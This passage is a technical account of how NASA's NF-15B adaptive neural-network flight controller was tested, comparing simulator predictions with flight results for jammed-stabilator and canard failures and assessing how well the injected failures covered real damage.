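Most tests of a flight controller take place in simulators, where a crash does no damage and engineers can repeat a run exactly. The F-15 team used several, from a few equations on a desktop computer to real flight computers connected to a cockpit, and later compared some of the predictions with flight results. With the network off, the simulators predicted the motion of an aircraft with a jammed stabilator fairly well. They overestimated the effect of the canard failure, and the team's published predictions did not include a roll oscillation that one pilot experienced with the network on.

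### From a desktop model to a parked aircraft

Jacklin and colleagues describe a hierarchy of test beds, which runs roughly from the simplest to the most realistic.

| Test bed | What it contains | What it can newly reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer | Control laws and a linear model of the aircraft | Whether a learning method works at all, and with which gains |
| Workstation | Nonlinear equations, sensor errors, moving actuators | Effects of large manoeuvres and of surfaces reaching their stops |
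| Simulator with a cockpit | A detailed aircraft model, some flight hardware, a view outside | How pilots react |
| Hardware-in-the-loop simulator | The actual flight computer | Timing, faulty data links, differences in arithmetic between computers |
| Aircraft in the loop | The real aircraft on the ground, or a rig built from its parts | Effects of real wiring, actuators and sensor noise |
| Motion-based simulator | A cockpit that moves | How pilots react to some of the sensations of flight |

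A jammed surface shows why the desktop level is not enough. In the linear equation $\dot{x} = Ax + Bu$, an aircraft in steady flight stays there if nobody moves the controls. A stabilator locked four degrees from trim goes on pushing the tail, which adds a constant term $d$:

$$\dot{x} = Ax + Bu + d$$

No choice of $A$ and $B$ can reproduce that push. But once the other surfaces have moved to cancel $d$, a linear model works again for small movements around the new steady state. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007) used a linear model this way in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* and found that locking a surface at trim, two degrees away or four degrees away gave practically the same response to small stick movements. In a full-stick roll, locks farther from trim can produce a different response because the remaining surfaces start closer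 to their stops, which a linear model does not include.

An airframe's flexibility can also make simulation results misleading. Bomben and colleagues describe an early controller with very high gains, which handled failures so well in simulation that the neural network had little to do. But the controller did not filter out the airframe's bending vibrations well enough, and a fast controller that reacts to such vibrations can make them worse. When the engineers lowered the gains, the aircraft became much harder to control after a failure and the network had to contribute far more. The first simulations had therefore underestimated how much the design would depend on the network, its least predictable part.

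Simulating with real computers captures effects that a desktop model includes only if somebody thinks to add them, such as the delay between the network and the flight computers. Boeing ran hardware-in-the-loop simulations in St Louis with the real flight control computers, engine controllers and cockpit displays. Pilots there found several places where the cockpit controls departed from their specification, and the project accepted these discrepancies. Turning on the network with a failure selected could take 14 switch and button presses, so the procedure was worth rehearsing.

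Jacklin and colleagues advise engineers to use the simplest test bed as much as possible, mainly because of cost. A desktop model can compare many designs quickly, and a detailed aerodynamic model is worth building only after the basic learning method has proved sound. They also recommend regularly comparing the linear model with a nonlinear one, in case the simple results no longer apply. The F-15 team followed much the same order. Larson and colleagues report that the program for the flight processor came last, after many runs, some with pilots, in a six-degree-of-freedom simulation, which calculates movement along three axes and rotation about them.

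The cheapest level of simulation still has to suit the question being tested. Bomben and colleagues report that the team often had to tune the design in the piloted simulator because linear models were not good enough. They also note that the usual standards for aircraft models do not cover how pitch controls disturb roll and yaw, or how roll and yaw controls disturb pitch. This coupling matters little when the aircraft is working normally, but it causes most of the difficulty when one stabilator is jammed.

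### One check-case on three computers

Before trusting a simulation of the network, a team has to know that the network does the same calculation in the simulator as in the aircraft. The developer's check-case, a set of inputs and expected outputs, was used to test this. The F-15 team changed little between its three runs, which makes a fault easier to locate.

A wrong answer in the first run, in Simulink, would mean that the developer and the test team had different models or settings. A new discrepancy in the second run, which used the generated C code, would point to the code generator. Any further discrepancy in the third run, on the flight processor, would come from the compiler, the handwritten connecting code or the simulated data buses.

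The buses reduced each 64-bit number to 16 bits, which always caused a small discrepancy, so the team had to allow a tolerance. A generous tolerance would be dangerous because it could hide faults. If a bus carried roll rates from −300 to 300 degrees per second, a tolerance of 1 per cent of that range would be 6 degrees per second, and a fault that turned 10 into 5 would pass. Small differences can also accumulate in the weights, so a 20-second run, which contains 1,600 updates, is a stricter test than a single calculation.

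The team also flew the simulated aircraft with the network running first in software and then on the flight processor. In each run, a script moved the stick and pedals one way and then the other. The engineers compared the aircraft's attitude, rotation rates and accelerations, the control surface positions and the network's commands between the two runs. This tested the program in a closed loop, where an error in one command changes the inputs to the next. The comparison could not show whether the simulated aircraft moved like the real one, because both runs used the same simulation.

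### Replaying a flight in the simulator

For that comparison, the team recorded a pilot's movements of the stick, rudder pedals and throttle in flight and fed them into the simulator. An accurate simulator should then reproduce the aircraft's motion. In one example from Larson and colleagues, the Generation 2a controller was flying at Mach 0.75 and 20,000 feet, and the software locked the left stabilator at trim 7.5 seconds into the manoeuvre. They plotted the flight and simulator results on the same axes for the angle of attack, the bank angle, the three rotation rates and the network's three outputs.

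The curves matched very well, apart from the network's yaw signal, which was very small. Larson and colleagues remark that yaw is hard to match even in a healthy aircraft. The agreement in bank angle is impressive because a roll-rate error of only half a degree per second in the simulation would put the bank angle off by 10 degrees after 20 seconds, and a recording contains no pilot to correct it. However, Larson and colleagues judged the match by eye, and the example covers one manoeuvre with one failure.

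Replaying recorded stick movements also cannot test for pilot-induced oscillation, because the recorded pilot was reacting to the real aircraft and the inputs stay the same even if the simulated aircraft moves differently. The oscillation arises when the pilot and the aircraft keep reacting to each other, so a test must leave both free to respond.

Recorded inputs were still better than artificial ones for some purposes. In the simulations of structural loads after a network fault, preprogrammed stick movements sometimes made a failure look worse than it was. The team repeated those runs with recorded inputs, in which a pilot had compensated for the reduced stability.

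### The locked stabilator in flight

Two pilots evaluated Generation 2 in 2006. They first flew the undamaged aircraft, then flew with the left stabilator locked at trim or at one of two other positions, and finally flew with both the failure and the network active. They did all the handling evaluations at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75.

In the formation task, the pilot flew beside an F-18, deliberately moved out of position and then corrected. Good performance meant keeping a wingtip missile launcher lined up with a small area around the F-18's cockpit for 75 per cent of the time. In the other task, the pilot followed an F-18 through a 3g turn from 1,000 to 1,500 feet behind and tried to hold the gunsight within 5 mils of the target. A mil is about a thousandth of a radian, so 5 mils is about five feet at a distance of 1,000 feet.

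The pilots gave Cooper–Harper ratings, which run from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). Ratings of 1–3 correspond to Level 1 flying qualities, 4–6 to Level 2, and 7–9 to Level 3. A separate scale for pilot-induced oscillation starts at 1, which means no tendency to oscillate. The table shows the ratings for precise position-keeping in formation.

| Left stabilator locked | Pilot | Handling, network off | Handling, network on | Oscillation, network off | Oscillation, network on |
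|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At trim | A | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4, later 3 | 4, improving to 3 |
| At trim | B | 4 | Pitch 4, roll 7 | 4 | Pitch 2, roll 4 |
| −2 degrees from trim | A | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| −2 degrees from trim | B | 3 | Pitch 4, roll 7 | 2 | Pitch 2, roll 5 |
| −4 degrees from trim | A | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| −4 degrees from trim | B | 3 | Pitch 4, roll 4 | 2 | Pitch 2, roll 2 |

Both pilots had given a handling rating of 2 with no failure. The team expected the failures to be much worse than they were, leaving the network plenty to improve. Pilot A's first flight with the stabilator locked at trim seemed to confirm this. The pilot rated it 5 and complained of a "real huge PIO tendency", but a fault in a control channel ended the flight before the pilot could try the network. On a later flight, Pilot A rated the same failure 3, with the network still off.

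Bosworth and Williams-Hayes attribute the change to practice. The pilots had unconsciously started to move the stick diagonally, which cancelled the roll that came with each pitch command. Pilot A improved from 5 to 3 without the network, so comparing that pilot's first flight with the later one would wrongly credit the network with the improvement. Bomben and colleagues suggest using guest pilots who go straight to the large failures without first getting used to the small ones.

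The network improved the response in pitch. With the stabilator locked two degrees from trim, pilot A found the aircraft less sluggish and said, "I don't feel the coupling." Measurements support both remarks. The frequency at which the aircraft's pitch responded most strongly to the stick rose from about 2.1 to almost 3 radians per second, closer to the reference model. Near that higher frequency, the unwanted roll produced by a pitch command fell by about 30 per cent. The response still differed from the reference model enough for a pilot to notice, possibly because one of the pitch weights had reached its cap.

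Pilot B's two ratings of 7 in roll were the worst of the series. To find the cause, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes took the weights recorded at the end of each formation task and held them constant in their linear model. In pilot B's two bad cases, the roll response fell off sharply at stick frequencies above 4 to 5 radians per second (roughly 0.7 cycles a second). The main cause in the case they examined was a pitch weight that fed the roll command into the pitch axis. When they changed it from 0.33 to zero in the model, the roll response looked normal again, but sideways stick movements disturbed the pitch more.

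A better remedy would have been to move one of the roll weights from −0.15 to its limit of −0.50, which would have restored the roll response with no apparent drawback. The network did not do this because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone, even while the aircraft was oscillating. The engineers had sized the dead zones in the simulator by flying moderately aggressive manoeuvres with a healthy aircraft and adding 20 per cent to the errors they saw. This stopped the network from adapting when the aircraft was healthy, as intended, but it also stopped part of the network from adapting when something was wrong.

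The results also depended on the task. In the 3g turn, the network made pilot B's oscillations worse in pitch, not in roll. With the stabilator locked at trim, the oscillation rating went from 2 to 5 in pitch but improved from 2 to 1 in roll. Pilot A found it easier to bring the gunsight onto the target with the network on (the rating improved from 5 to 3 with the stabilator locked at trim) but also noticed more tendency to oscillate. Testing only the formation task would have missed the problem in pitch.

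Generation 2a did better in later flights. For precise formation flying with the stabilator locked at trim, Burken and colleagues report average ratings of 4 without a network, 5 with Generation 2 and 3 with Generation 2a. The average of 4 matches the table's ratings of 5, 3 and 4, so it includes pilot A's unpractised attempt. Without that attempt it would be 3.5, and Generation 2a's advantage over flying without a network would shrink from one point to half a point. Burken and colleagues say a definitive rating would need more data. The smaller roll-rate errors mentioned earlier are firmer evidence, and Generation 2a also had the smallest pitch-rate errors.

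### Whether simulation predicted the oscillation

The linear model's predictions were most accurate with the network off. To check them, pilots flew frequency sweeps, moving the stick back and forth slowly and then progressively faster. Engineers can use recordings of these sweeps to calculate how strongly the aircraft responds at each frequency and how far its response lags behind the stick. The model predicted the pitch response to pitch commands and the roll response to roll commands well. It also predicted the unwanted roll from pitch commands well, including that pulling the stick back would make the aircraft roll faster than it pitched. It was less accurate for the unwanted pitch from roll commands, especially at low frequencies.

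Bomben and colleagues compare sweeps from flight with sweeps from the nonlinear simulation for a stabilator locked at trim, again without the network. A damping ratio measures how quickly an oscillation dies away. Coherence, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how much of the recorded motion can be explained as a linear response to the stick.

| Measure | Flight, pilot A | Simulator, pilot A | Simulator, pilot B | Simulator, automated |
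|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural frequency in pitch (radians per second) | 2.11 | 1.96 | 2.12 | 1.96 |
| Damping ratio in pitch | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Time constant in roll (seconds) | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Calculated Cooper–Harper rating | 8.4 | 7.7 | 6.5 | 7.4 |
| Minimum coherence | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

The frequencies and time constants agree closely, but the damping does not. In a simple second-order system, the response to a sudden command overshoots by about 4 per cent at a damping ratio of 0.72 and by about 22 per cent at 0.43. The real aircraft therefore seems to have been more prone to overshoot than the simulated one, although the low coherence makes the flight figure the least certain of the four.

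The Smith–Geddes criterion, a standard formula for predicting pilot-induced oscillation, gave a positive result for all four sets of data. Simulation therefore did predict an oscillation, but with the network off, and Bomben and colleagues offer as confirmation the example of a pitch oscillation from pilot A's first flight. The calculated handling ratings were too pessimistic, ranging from 6.5 to 8.4, while the pilots' actual ratings for this failure without the network were between 3 and 6.

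In published simulations from 2006, Burken and colleagues locked the right stabilator four degrees from trim at Mach 0.7 and about 20,000 feet. The results predicted that, during roll commands, the network would cut the disturbance in normal acceleration (the g-force felt by the pilot) by about 40 per cent and reduce unwanted yawing and sideslip. But the stick movements were preprogrammed and were not adjusted to correct the aircraft's attitude. Because no pilot was reacting to the aircraft, the simulations could not have shown pilot-induced oscillation.

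The roll oscillation that pilot B encountered with the network on does not appear in these results or in the predictions that Bomben and colleagues compare with flight. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes could reproduce the odd roll response in their linear model afterwards, but only with network weights recorded in flight. The aircraft model was evidently good enough to show the problem, but the team had lacked the right weights, which depended on how a particular pilot flew a particular task.

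### The destabilising canard failure

The other injected failure applied a multiplier to the canards' response to angle of attack. A multiplier of 1 left them working normally, 0 held them still, and a negative value moved them the wrong way, which made the aircraft less stable in pitch. In the 2006 simulations, with a multiplier of −0.5 and no network, the nose overshot two or three times after each command. With the network on, the oscillation died away faster, and by the third command the aircraft's response was very close to what the pilot had asked for.

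In flight, the same failure was milder than the simulator had predicted, so the network had less to correct. The network still helped in formation flight, where pilot A's rating for precise flying improved from 3 to 2 and pilot B's from 4 to 2. In the 3g turn, pilot B found the pitch slightly better but the roll slightly worse. In response, the team prepared software with larger multipliers.

*Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* (Bosworth, 2008) reports on those larger failures, using two stability margins as the main measures. The gain margin here is how far the control loop's strength could fall before the aircraft became unstable, and the phase margin is how much extra lag the loop could tolerate.

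| Canard multiplier | Gain margin, network off / on (decibels) | Phase margin, network off / on (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 5.3 / 6.3 | 47.3 / 47.1 |
| −1.00 | 3.1 / 6.5 | 41.3 / 47.3 |
| −1.25 | 2.5 / 4.6 | 27.6 / 41.3 |
| −1.50 | 1.7 / 5.0 | 17.4 / 46.3 |
| −1.75 | 0.6 / not yet flown | 12.4 / not yet flown |

At −1.50 without the network, a loss of 1.7 decibels, or about 18 per cent of the loop's strength, would have made the aircraft unstable. With the network, it could have lost about 44 per cent. This is the clearest benefit that any of the flights found. The improvement in tolerance of time delays was smaller. Dividing the phase margin, in radians, by the frequency at which it applies gives the extra delay that would cause instability:

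$$\frac{0.304}{1.98} \approx 0.15 \text{ seconds without the network}, \qquad \frac{0.808}{3.91} \approx 0.21 \text{ seconds with it}$$

The network almost tripled the phase margin but also made the loop faster, and a given delay matters more in a faster loop. At −0.50, by the same calculation, the network reduced the tolerable delay from 0.24 to 0.21 seconds.

These margins also treat the network as if it had stopped learning. They could not be measured directly, so Bosworth calculated them from pilots' frequency sweeps and a model of the controller, using the network's average weights during each sweep. But the weights did not always settle. When the pilot repeated the sweep at −1.50 without resetting the network, the weights changed further and one reached its limit. The aircraft then followed the reference model more closely, but a new resonance began to appear at about 15 radians per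 second, and the margin against too much gain shrank. The learning rule responds to tracking errors and does not measure stability, so it can keep improving tracking while reducing stability. Ordinary flight would not include the fastest part of a sweep, but Bosworth notes that gusts or violent avoidance manoeuvres might have a similar effect.

### Conditions that nobody flew

The team had cleared the controller for altitudes from 15,000 to 35,000 feet and speeds up to Mach 0.95. It chose two points for demonstrating adaptation to failures, Mach 0.75 at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.90 at 25,000 feet. In the 2006 flights it used the network at only the first of these and left the second for later. The good match with Generation 2a also came from the first point.

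Agreement between simulator and flight at the tested point is evidence that the simulator's aerodynamic data, time delays and copy of the network were all correct, or at least that their errors cancelled. It also supports predictions for nearby speeds and heights, because the forces on a subsonic aircraft usually change smoothly, but this support weakens further from the tested point. The force from a control surface depends on dynamic pressure, the pressure of the oncoming air due to its speed. Dynamic pressure at the tested point is about 383 pounds per square foot in standard air, but the software allowed up to 733 with the stabilator locked at trim. A degree of stabilator movement could therefore have nearly twice the effect, and a network that corrected errors smoothly at the tested point might overcorrect.

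Simulators can also match flights with injected failures more easily than they can predict the effects of real damage. For the injected failures, the simulator and the aircraft received the same software command to hold a surface at a known angle. A missile or a collision might jam a stabilator, bend it and tear away part of the wing, and no simulator would have the resulting values of $A$ and $B$ in advance.

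The team had compared its structural loads model with measurements from instrumented flights, but the model still underpredicted some loads. The team flew only manoeuvres in which the model predicted at most 70 per cent of the design limit, yet a few loads on the ailerons reached 84 per cent. This was safe because the team had left a margin and approached each new condition in small steps, starting with the mildest failures and adjusting the model's limits as flight data came in.

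## Choosing the failures to inject

The F-15 team chose failures that software could impose on a healthy aircraft and then remove. Its published list had 13 failures in two families, and pilots flew with 11 of them in 2006, one at a time. The engineers had also tuned the controller on these kinds of failure, which weakens the claim that it could handle unforeseen damage.

### Changes to the aircraft and changes to its controls

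NASA's engineers named failures after the matrix they alter in the linear equation $\dot{x} = Ax + Bu$. A-matrix failures affect the aircraft's response to its own motion, and B-matrix failures affect its response to its controls. Burken and Larson call both kinds common in aircraft accidents. Bosworth cites a 1984 accident in which the US Air Force lost a B-1A bomber after its wing sweep changed without the matching transfer of fuel. The aircraft became too unstable for its control system to handle.

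To imitate an A-matrix failure, the team multiplied the canards' response to the angle of attack by a number $m$. The unaltered response makes the aircraft roughly neutral in pitch, so that after a disturbance it tends neither to return nor to diverge. The canards are control surfaces, so the multiplier may look like a B-matrix failure, but the algebra shows otherwise. If $u_s$ stands for the surfaces that the pitch controller moves and $K$ for the normal canard response, then

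$$\dot{x} = Ax + B_s u_s + B_c(mKx) = (A + mB_cK)\,x + B_s u_s$$

The multiplier ends up in the bracket with $A$. The controller has the same controls as before, but the aircraft behaves differently.

A rough calculation shows how differently. Let $C_0$ be the destabilising pitching moment per degree of angle of attack when the canards stay still. If the normal response ($m = 1$) cancels it exactly, the remaining moment is

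$$C(m) = (1 - m)\,C_0$$

A multiplier of 0 produces the same instability as fixed canards, 0.8 produces a fifth as much, and −0.5 produces one and a half times as much. The real effect at −0.5 was milder than the simulator predicted, so these figures indicate only relative size.

A locked stabilator changes $B$. Suppose the controller sends a pitch command $e$ to both stabilators and a roll command $a$ in opposite directions, so that the left one moves by $e + a$ and the right one by $e - a$. The pitching moment $M$ depends on the sum of the two deflections and the rolling moment $R$ on their difference, with constants $b_M$ and $b_R$. Locking the left stabilator at trim sets its deflection to zero:

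$$\begin{pmatrix} M \\ R \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2b_M & 0 \\ 0 & 2b_R \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} e \\ a \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{becomes} \quad \begin{pmatrix} M \\ R \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} b_M & -b_M \\ -b_R & b_R \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} e \\ a \end{pmatrix}$$

The new matrix contains the halved response and the cross-coupling described earlier. One of its rows is also a multiple of the other, so the remaining stabilator cannot control pitch and roll separately, and the ailerons have to compensate.

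Neither method simulates a surface that has broken off. Losing a surface would change both matrices and, if the damage were on one side, would also push the aircraft constantly off balance.

### The menu on the F-15

The pilot used a cockpit display to set the permitted flight limits (Pick-a-Limit), the failure (Dial-a-Gain) and the network (Choose-a-Test). Larson and colleagues print one of eight sets of Dial-a-Gain options. Three of that set's 16 entries have no failure.

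| Failure | Setting | Dynamic pressure limit (pounds per square foot) | Flown in 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left stabilator locked | At trim, or −2 degrees from it | 733 | Yes |
| Left stabilator locked | −4 degrees | 550 | Yes |
| Left stabilator locked | +2 degrees | 733 | No |
| Left stabilator locked | +4 degrees | 550 | No |
| Canard multiplier | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0 and −0.2 | 733 | Yes, but pilots rated only 0.2 |
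| Canard multiplier | −0.5 | 550 | Yes, with ratings |

Choose-a-Test had 13 network options. Five were versions of the sigma-pi network. The other eight were two further networks, each with a choice of four sources for the sideslip angle, because the team did not trust the quality of that signal. Pairing every failure with every network gives

$$13 \times 13 = 169$$

combinations. With two flight conditions, three manoeuvres and ten possible moments for the failure, the total would be 10,140.

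Bomben and colleagues put the number of possible cockpit configurations at about 450. (They don't show the arithmetic, but two sets of flight limits, 15 failure options and 15 network options would give exactly 450.) Checking them all on the ground would have required many tests, so the team used a small subset. In its 2006 flights, the team used a single learning network and compared it with the same controller with learning switched off. Those flights therefore covered at most 11 of the 169 pairs. Pilots rated handling under five failures: the three stabilator locks and the two canard multipliers marked in the table.

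Burken and Larson's 2009 presentation gives the canard range as 0.8 to −1.75 instead of 0.8 to −0.5, probably because it includes the later flights with larger multipliers. By the rough formula above, −1.75 gives 2.75 times the instability of fixed canards. Bosworth reports that at this value the aircraft without the network was only just stable, so there was little room to go further and still compare the two controllers safely.

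The original range also consisted mostly of easier failures. Six of its eight multipliers were between 0 and 0.8, where the canards still helped or at worst did nothing. Only two made the canards move the wrong way.

### How the team narrowed the choice

NASA allowed a failure in flight only if it was judged safe at subsonic speeds, based on handling and structural loads, and pilots had already tried it in a simulator. The team first flew with the network on and no failure, then introduced the canard failures, and finally the locked stabilator.

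Each new test point also had to pass a set of clearance manoeuvres before any pilot could rate it. These included sharp taps on the controls, frequency sweeps, turns at 3g and 4g, half-stick rolls and 3g rolling reversals. Pilots switched off the research controller during the turns, rolls and reversals to see how violently the aircraft reacted.

Bomben and colleagues explain that the team ruled out stabilator locks beyond four degrees because the aircraft would have jolted too hard if a detected fault or another aircraft's wake had caused a sudden return to normal control. This limit was specific to the experiment, since a stabilator that has really jammed does not free itself when the software changes modes. It kept the crew safe, but it meant that the flight programme did not test larger jams, where an adaptive controller might matter most.

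The flights also left out the two positive locks. NASA first planned to lock the *right* stabilator at trim and at two and four degrees either way, but the final menu used the left. The change of side should matter little because the aircraft is almost symmetrical, so a right-hand jam is close to a mirror image of a left-hand one. But on either side, jams at +4 and −4 degrees are not mirror images, because one pushes the nose up and the other pushes it down.

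The team's settings suggest that the direction of the lock mattered. For each failure, the engineers used the simulator to tune how fast the boundary of the floating limiter could drift, which set how fast a sustained network command could grow. In roll, once the aircraft had settled after the failure, the permitted rates were 525 and 550 degrees per second cubed for locks at −2 and −4 degrees, and 700 and 850 for locks at +2 and +4 degrees. (The seconds are cubed because the network commands an angular acceleration and the limit applies to its rate of change.) The network apparently needed a higher limit for the positive locks, although this does not prove that those failures were worse. Pilots flew only the negative locks and the lock at trim.

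### The West Virginia simulator

Researchers at West Virginia University built their own F-15 simulator for the project and could try failures that were not available in the flight tests. The aircraft model in *Post-Failure Analisys of an Adaptive Predictor-Corrector Neural Controller on a Flight Simulator*, by Battipede, Gili and colleagues, consists of 42 tables of aerodynamic and thrust data, which NASA had released to universities for a design competition in 1990. The researchers added a model of failures in which a control surface could jam, lose part of its area, or both.

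A jam replaces the commanded deflection with a constant, while partial destruction multiplies the surface's effect by a fraction. If one stabilator kept 60 per cent of its effect, the pair would produce 80 per cent of its normal pitching moment, and each pitch command would also cause some roll. Losing part of the tail also reduces the aircraft's natural stability, so this failure changes both the A matrix and the B matrix.

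Battipede and colleagues published results for a jam in which the left stabilator stuck at −5 degrees after 48 seconds. They compared a conventional controller with four neural designs that had been trained in advance and kept learning during the run. The standard deviation of the roll-rate error was about 35 degrees per second with the conventional controller and 0.4 with the best neural one. Another neural design, trained with a different algorithm, did almost as badly as the conventional controller, at 34, so using a neural network did not guarantee success. The largest roll-rate error with the conventional controller was nearly 190 degrees per second, which suggests that it had largely lost control in roll, so beating it was not a demanding test.

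A second West Virginia study, *Performance Comparison of Different Neural Augmentation for the NASA Gen_2 IFCS F-15*, is closer to the F-15's actual controller. In it, Perhinschi, Burken and colleagues added three networks to the same dynamic inversion controller. EMRAN (Extended Minimal Resource Allocating Networks) adds neurons where its errors are large and prunes those it does not need. The single-hidden-layer network has a fixed structure. The sigma-pi network is the type that flew, but it includes the multiplied inputs that NASA left out of the aircraft's version.

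In *Addressing Control Research Issues Leading to Piloted Simulations*, Napolitano, Perhinschi and colleagues (2004) ran six cases at Mach 0.75 and 20,000 feet. They say they chose the cases in consultation with their technical monitor at NASA, and the flight condition because most of the research flying would take place at that condition. In five cases a control surface locked after 40 seconds. In the table, a "doublet" is a control movement one way and then the other, and the figures are standard deviations of the roll-rate error in degrees per second.

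| Case | No network | EMRAN | Sigma-pi | Single hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No failure, doublets | 4.41 | 3.42 | 6.29 | 4.09 |
| 2. Right stabilator at −4 degrees, no pilot input | 1.30 | 0.84 | 1.69 | 0.92 |
| 3. Right stabilator at −4 degrees, doublets | 4.98 | 4.01 | 6.29 | 5.39 |
| 4. Right stabilator at +8 degrees, no pilot input | Unstable | 1.30 | Unstable | 1.55 |
| 5. Left canard at −4 degrees, no pilot input | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
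| 6. Left canard at −4 degrees, doublets | 4.22 | 3.40 | 3.71 | 3.06 |

Errors can only be compared within a row, because the doublets alone cause larger errors than some of the failures. EMRAN was generally the most accurate in roll and pitch. In yaw, it was less accurate than using no network whenever the pilot moved the controls. In case 3, the yaw error was 2.56 with EMRAN, 1.65 with no network and 1.02 with the single-hidden-layer network.

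The sigma-pi figures for cases 1 and 3, including the means, are identical to four decimal places on all three axes. Only one of these cases has a jammed stabilator, so this is almost certainly a copying error, and at least one of the two sets of results is missing. In case 2, with the stabilator locked at −4 degrees, the sigma-pi network reduced the pitch error from 0.87 to 0.71 but increased the roll error by about 30 per cent.

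In case 4, with a jam at +8 degrees, the controller was unstable with the sigma-pi network, just as it was without a network. The other two networks kept the aircraft under control. The sigma-pi result contradicts the conclusion by Perhinschi and colleagues that all three networks were successful additions to the controller. Case 4 combines the largest jam with the positive direction, and there was no run at +4 or −8 degrees to show which caused the instability. Pilots did not fly with a jam at +4 or +8 degrees.

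### Failure modes and effects testing

The failures so far are ones the controller is supposed to overcome. A sensor or a data link can also fail, and then the controller may act on false information. In failure modes and effects testing, engineers list the parts of a system, work out how each could fail and what would happen if it did, and inject the faults to check their predictions.

Mackall and colleagues consider this one of the most challenging kinds of test because of the variety of failures and the ways they can combine. For the fixed-weight network, they call for failures of every input, including readings that are merely out of tolerance. Suppose that each of its eight inputs can fail in four ways: stuck, at zero, at full scale or wrong by a fixed amount. There are 32 single failures. Two inputs can fail together in

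$$\binom{8}{2} \times 4^2 = 448$$

ways, before the tester varies the size of the errors or the flight condition.

A complete failure is often easier to detect than a small error. If the angle-of-attack sensor reads 90 degrees, a range check will catch it, but the check will miss a reading of 7 degrees when the true angle is 5. As with a simulator error, an online-learning network could retain the effect of such an error in its weights after the reading has recovered.

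Sideslip was the most vulnerable signal on the F-15. Burken and Larson list it as one of the few inputs to the safety monitors without redundancy, and the Generation 2a yaw network learned from sideslip errors. If the sensor read two degrees too high, a controller trying to hold sideslip at zero would instead hold the aircraft at two degrees of sideslip. The software was meant to disengage at five degrees of sideslip in either direction. If that check used the same sensor, the software would disengage at three degrees on one side and seven on the other.

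Larson and colleagues' formal tests included failure modes and effects testing, in which pilots flew simulator cases with system faults inserted. The team judged all the results acceptable, but the published account does not list the faults. At Boeing, engineers injected failures into the real flight computers to check that the software detected them, but faults in the network itself had to be handled separately.

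The West Virginia team also designed a monitor to decide when it was safe to inject a failure. Napolitano and colleagues grouped the dangers into nine categories, including failed sensors or actuators, a fault in the research computer or data bus, unusual control activity and low fuel. The aircraft could not go straight from normal control to a simulated failure. The pilot first had to engage the research controller on the healthy aircraft, and the monitor would allow the failure only if it had detected no other problem. This is sensible for a research flight, but by design it rules out testing a real fault on top of an injected one.

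### The dimensions of failure coverage

Failure coverage has at least five dimensions: the type of failure, its size, the side of the aircraft it affects, its timing, and its combination with other failures. The table compares the F-15 flights with the simulator work described above.

| Dimension | F-15 flights | Simulators | Missing from the reported tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Altered canard response, locked stabilator | Also a single locked canard | Jammed ailerons or rudders, a surface torn off |
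| Size | Multipliers down to −1.75, locks from 0 to −4 degrees | Stabilator locks from −5 to +8 degrees | Larger jams |
| Side | Left | Left and right | Little, if the aircraft is nearly symmetrical |
| Timing | Steady flight | A fixed moment in each run | A range of moments during hard manoeuvres |
| Combination | One at a time | One at a time | Two injected failures, together or in sequence |

Failure size was covered less thoroughly than it appears. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found near-identical responses to small stick movements across the three locks, so for formation flying the locks amounted to one change in $B$ with three different initial jolts. The tests therefore covered the size of the jolt more thoroughly than the ability to adapt to different dynamics.

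The flight tests varied the timing of failures less than any other dimension. To clear each failure, pilots introduced it in steady flight at 1g. In a typical formation run, the stabilator locked at about one second and the pilot began moderately aggressive tracking at about 30 seconds, which gave the weights and the pilot time to adjust. Burken and colleagues show another run with a similar gap, where the failure came at 7 seconds and the first large corrections at 37 seconds. A missile, however, might hit an aircraft during a hard turn, when the stick is already well over and the remaining surfaces are close to their stops.

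The weights at the moment of failure also matter. Because of the dead zones, most runs began with weights close to zero. In a second failure, the weights would already have adapted to the first. Combining each of the five stabilator locks with each of the eight canard multipliers gives 40 pairs, or 80 sequences if order is counted, as it may need to be for a learning controller. The published set of failures included none of these combinations. A real fault can occur during another failure, as when a control-channel fault cut short pilot A's evaluation of a locked stabilator.

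### Whether the controller needs to know the failure

Bomben and colleagues state that Generation 2 needs no information about the nature or extent of a failure, or about the positions of the control surfaces. This is true of the learning rule, since no term in it identifies the failure.

The engineers, however, knew which failures they were designing for, and chose the networks' inputs to suit the two classes of failure. Correcting errors on each axis separately did not reduce the coupling enough after a stabilator jam, so they added paths from pitch to roll and from roll to pitch. Burken and colleagues say the team designed the Generation 2 learning gains specifically for those two classes. The team also had to set and test the dead zones for a given failure in the simulator, then check them against many others. Bomben and colleagues concede that this much tuning "contradicts the promise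 of robustness for the unforeseen failure".

Even in flight, the floating limiter relied on knowing the type and size of the injected failure in advance. Before a failure, a sustained roll command from the network could move the limiter's boundary at only 1 degree per second cubed, compared with 550 after the aircraft had settled with a stabilator locked at −4 degrees. The software could make this change because it had injected the failure itself. It would have had no advance information about a real jam, so the limiter would presumably have kept its tight setting and might have disengaged the network just when the pilot needed it. A production aircraft would need a limiter that worked without this information, or a reliable way to detect the failure.

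A fair test of the claim would hold back some failures during tuning, as a developer keeps test data separate from training data. The flights with larger canard multipliers come closest to this. The first software went no further than −0.5, yet the network still improved the stability margins at −1.5. Bosworth describes the same learning rule and method of setting the dead zones as in the earlier flights. If the team did not retune the gains in between, this is good evidence that the controller could cope with a more severe failure than its designers had planned for. The failure was still symmetrical and of the same type, so the flights provide no comparable evidence for a new type of damage, such as a missing piece of tail.

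## Testing with pilots in the simulator

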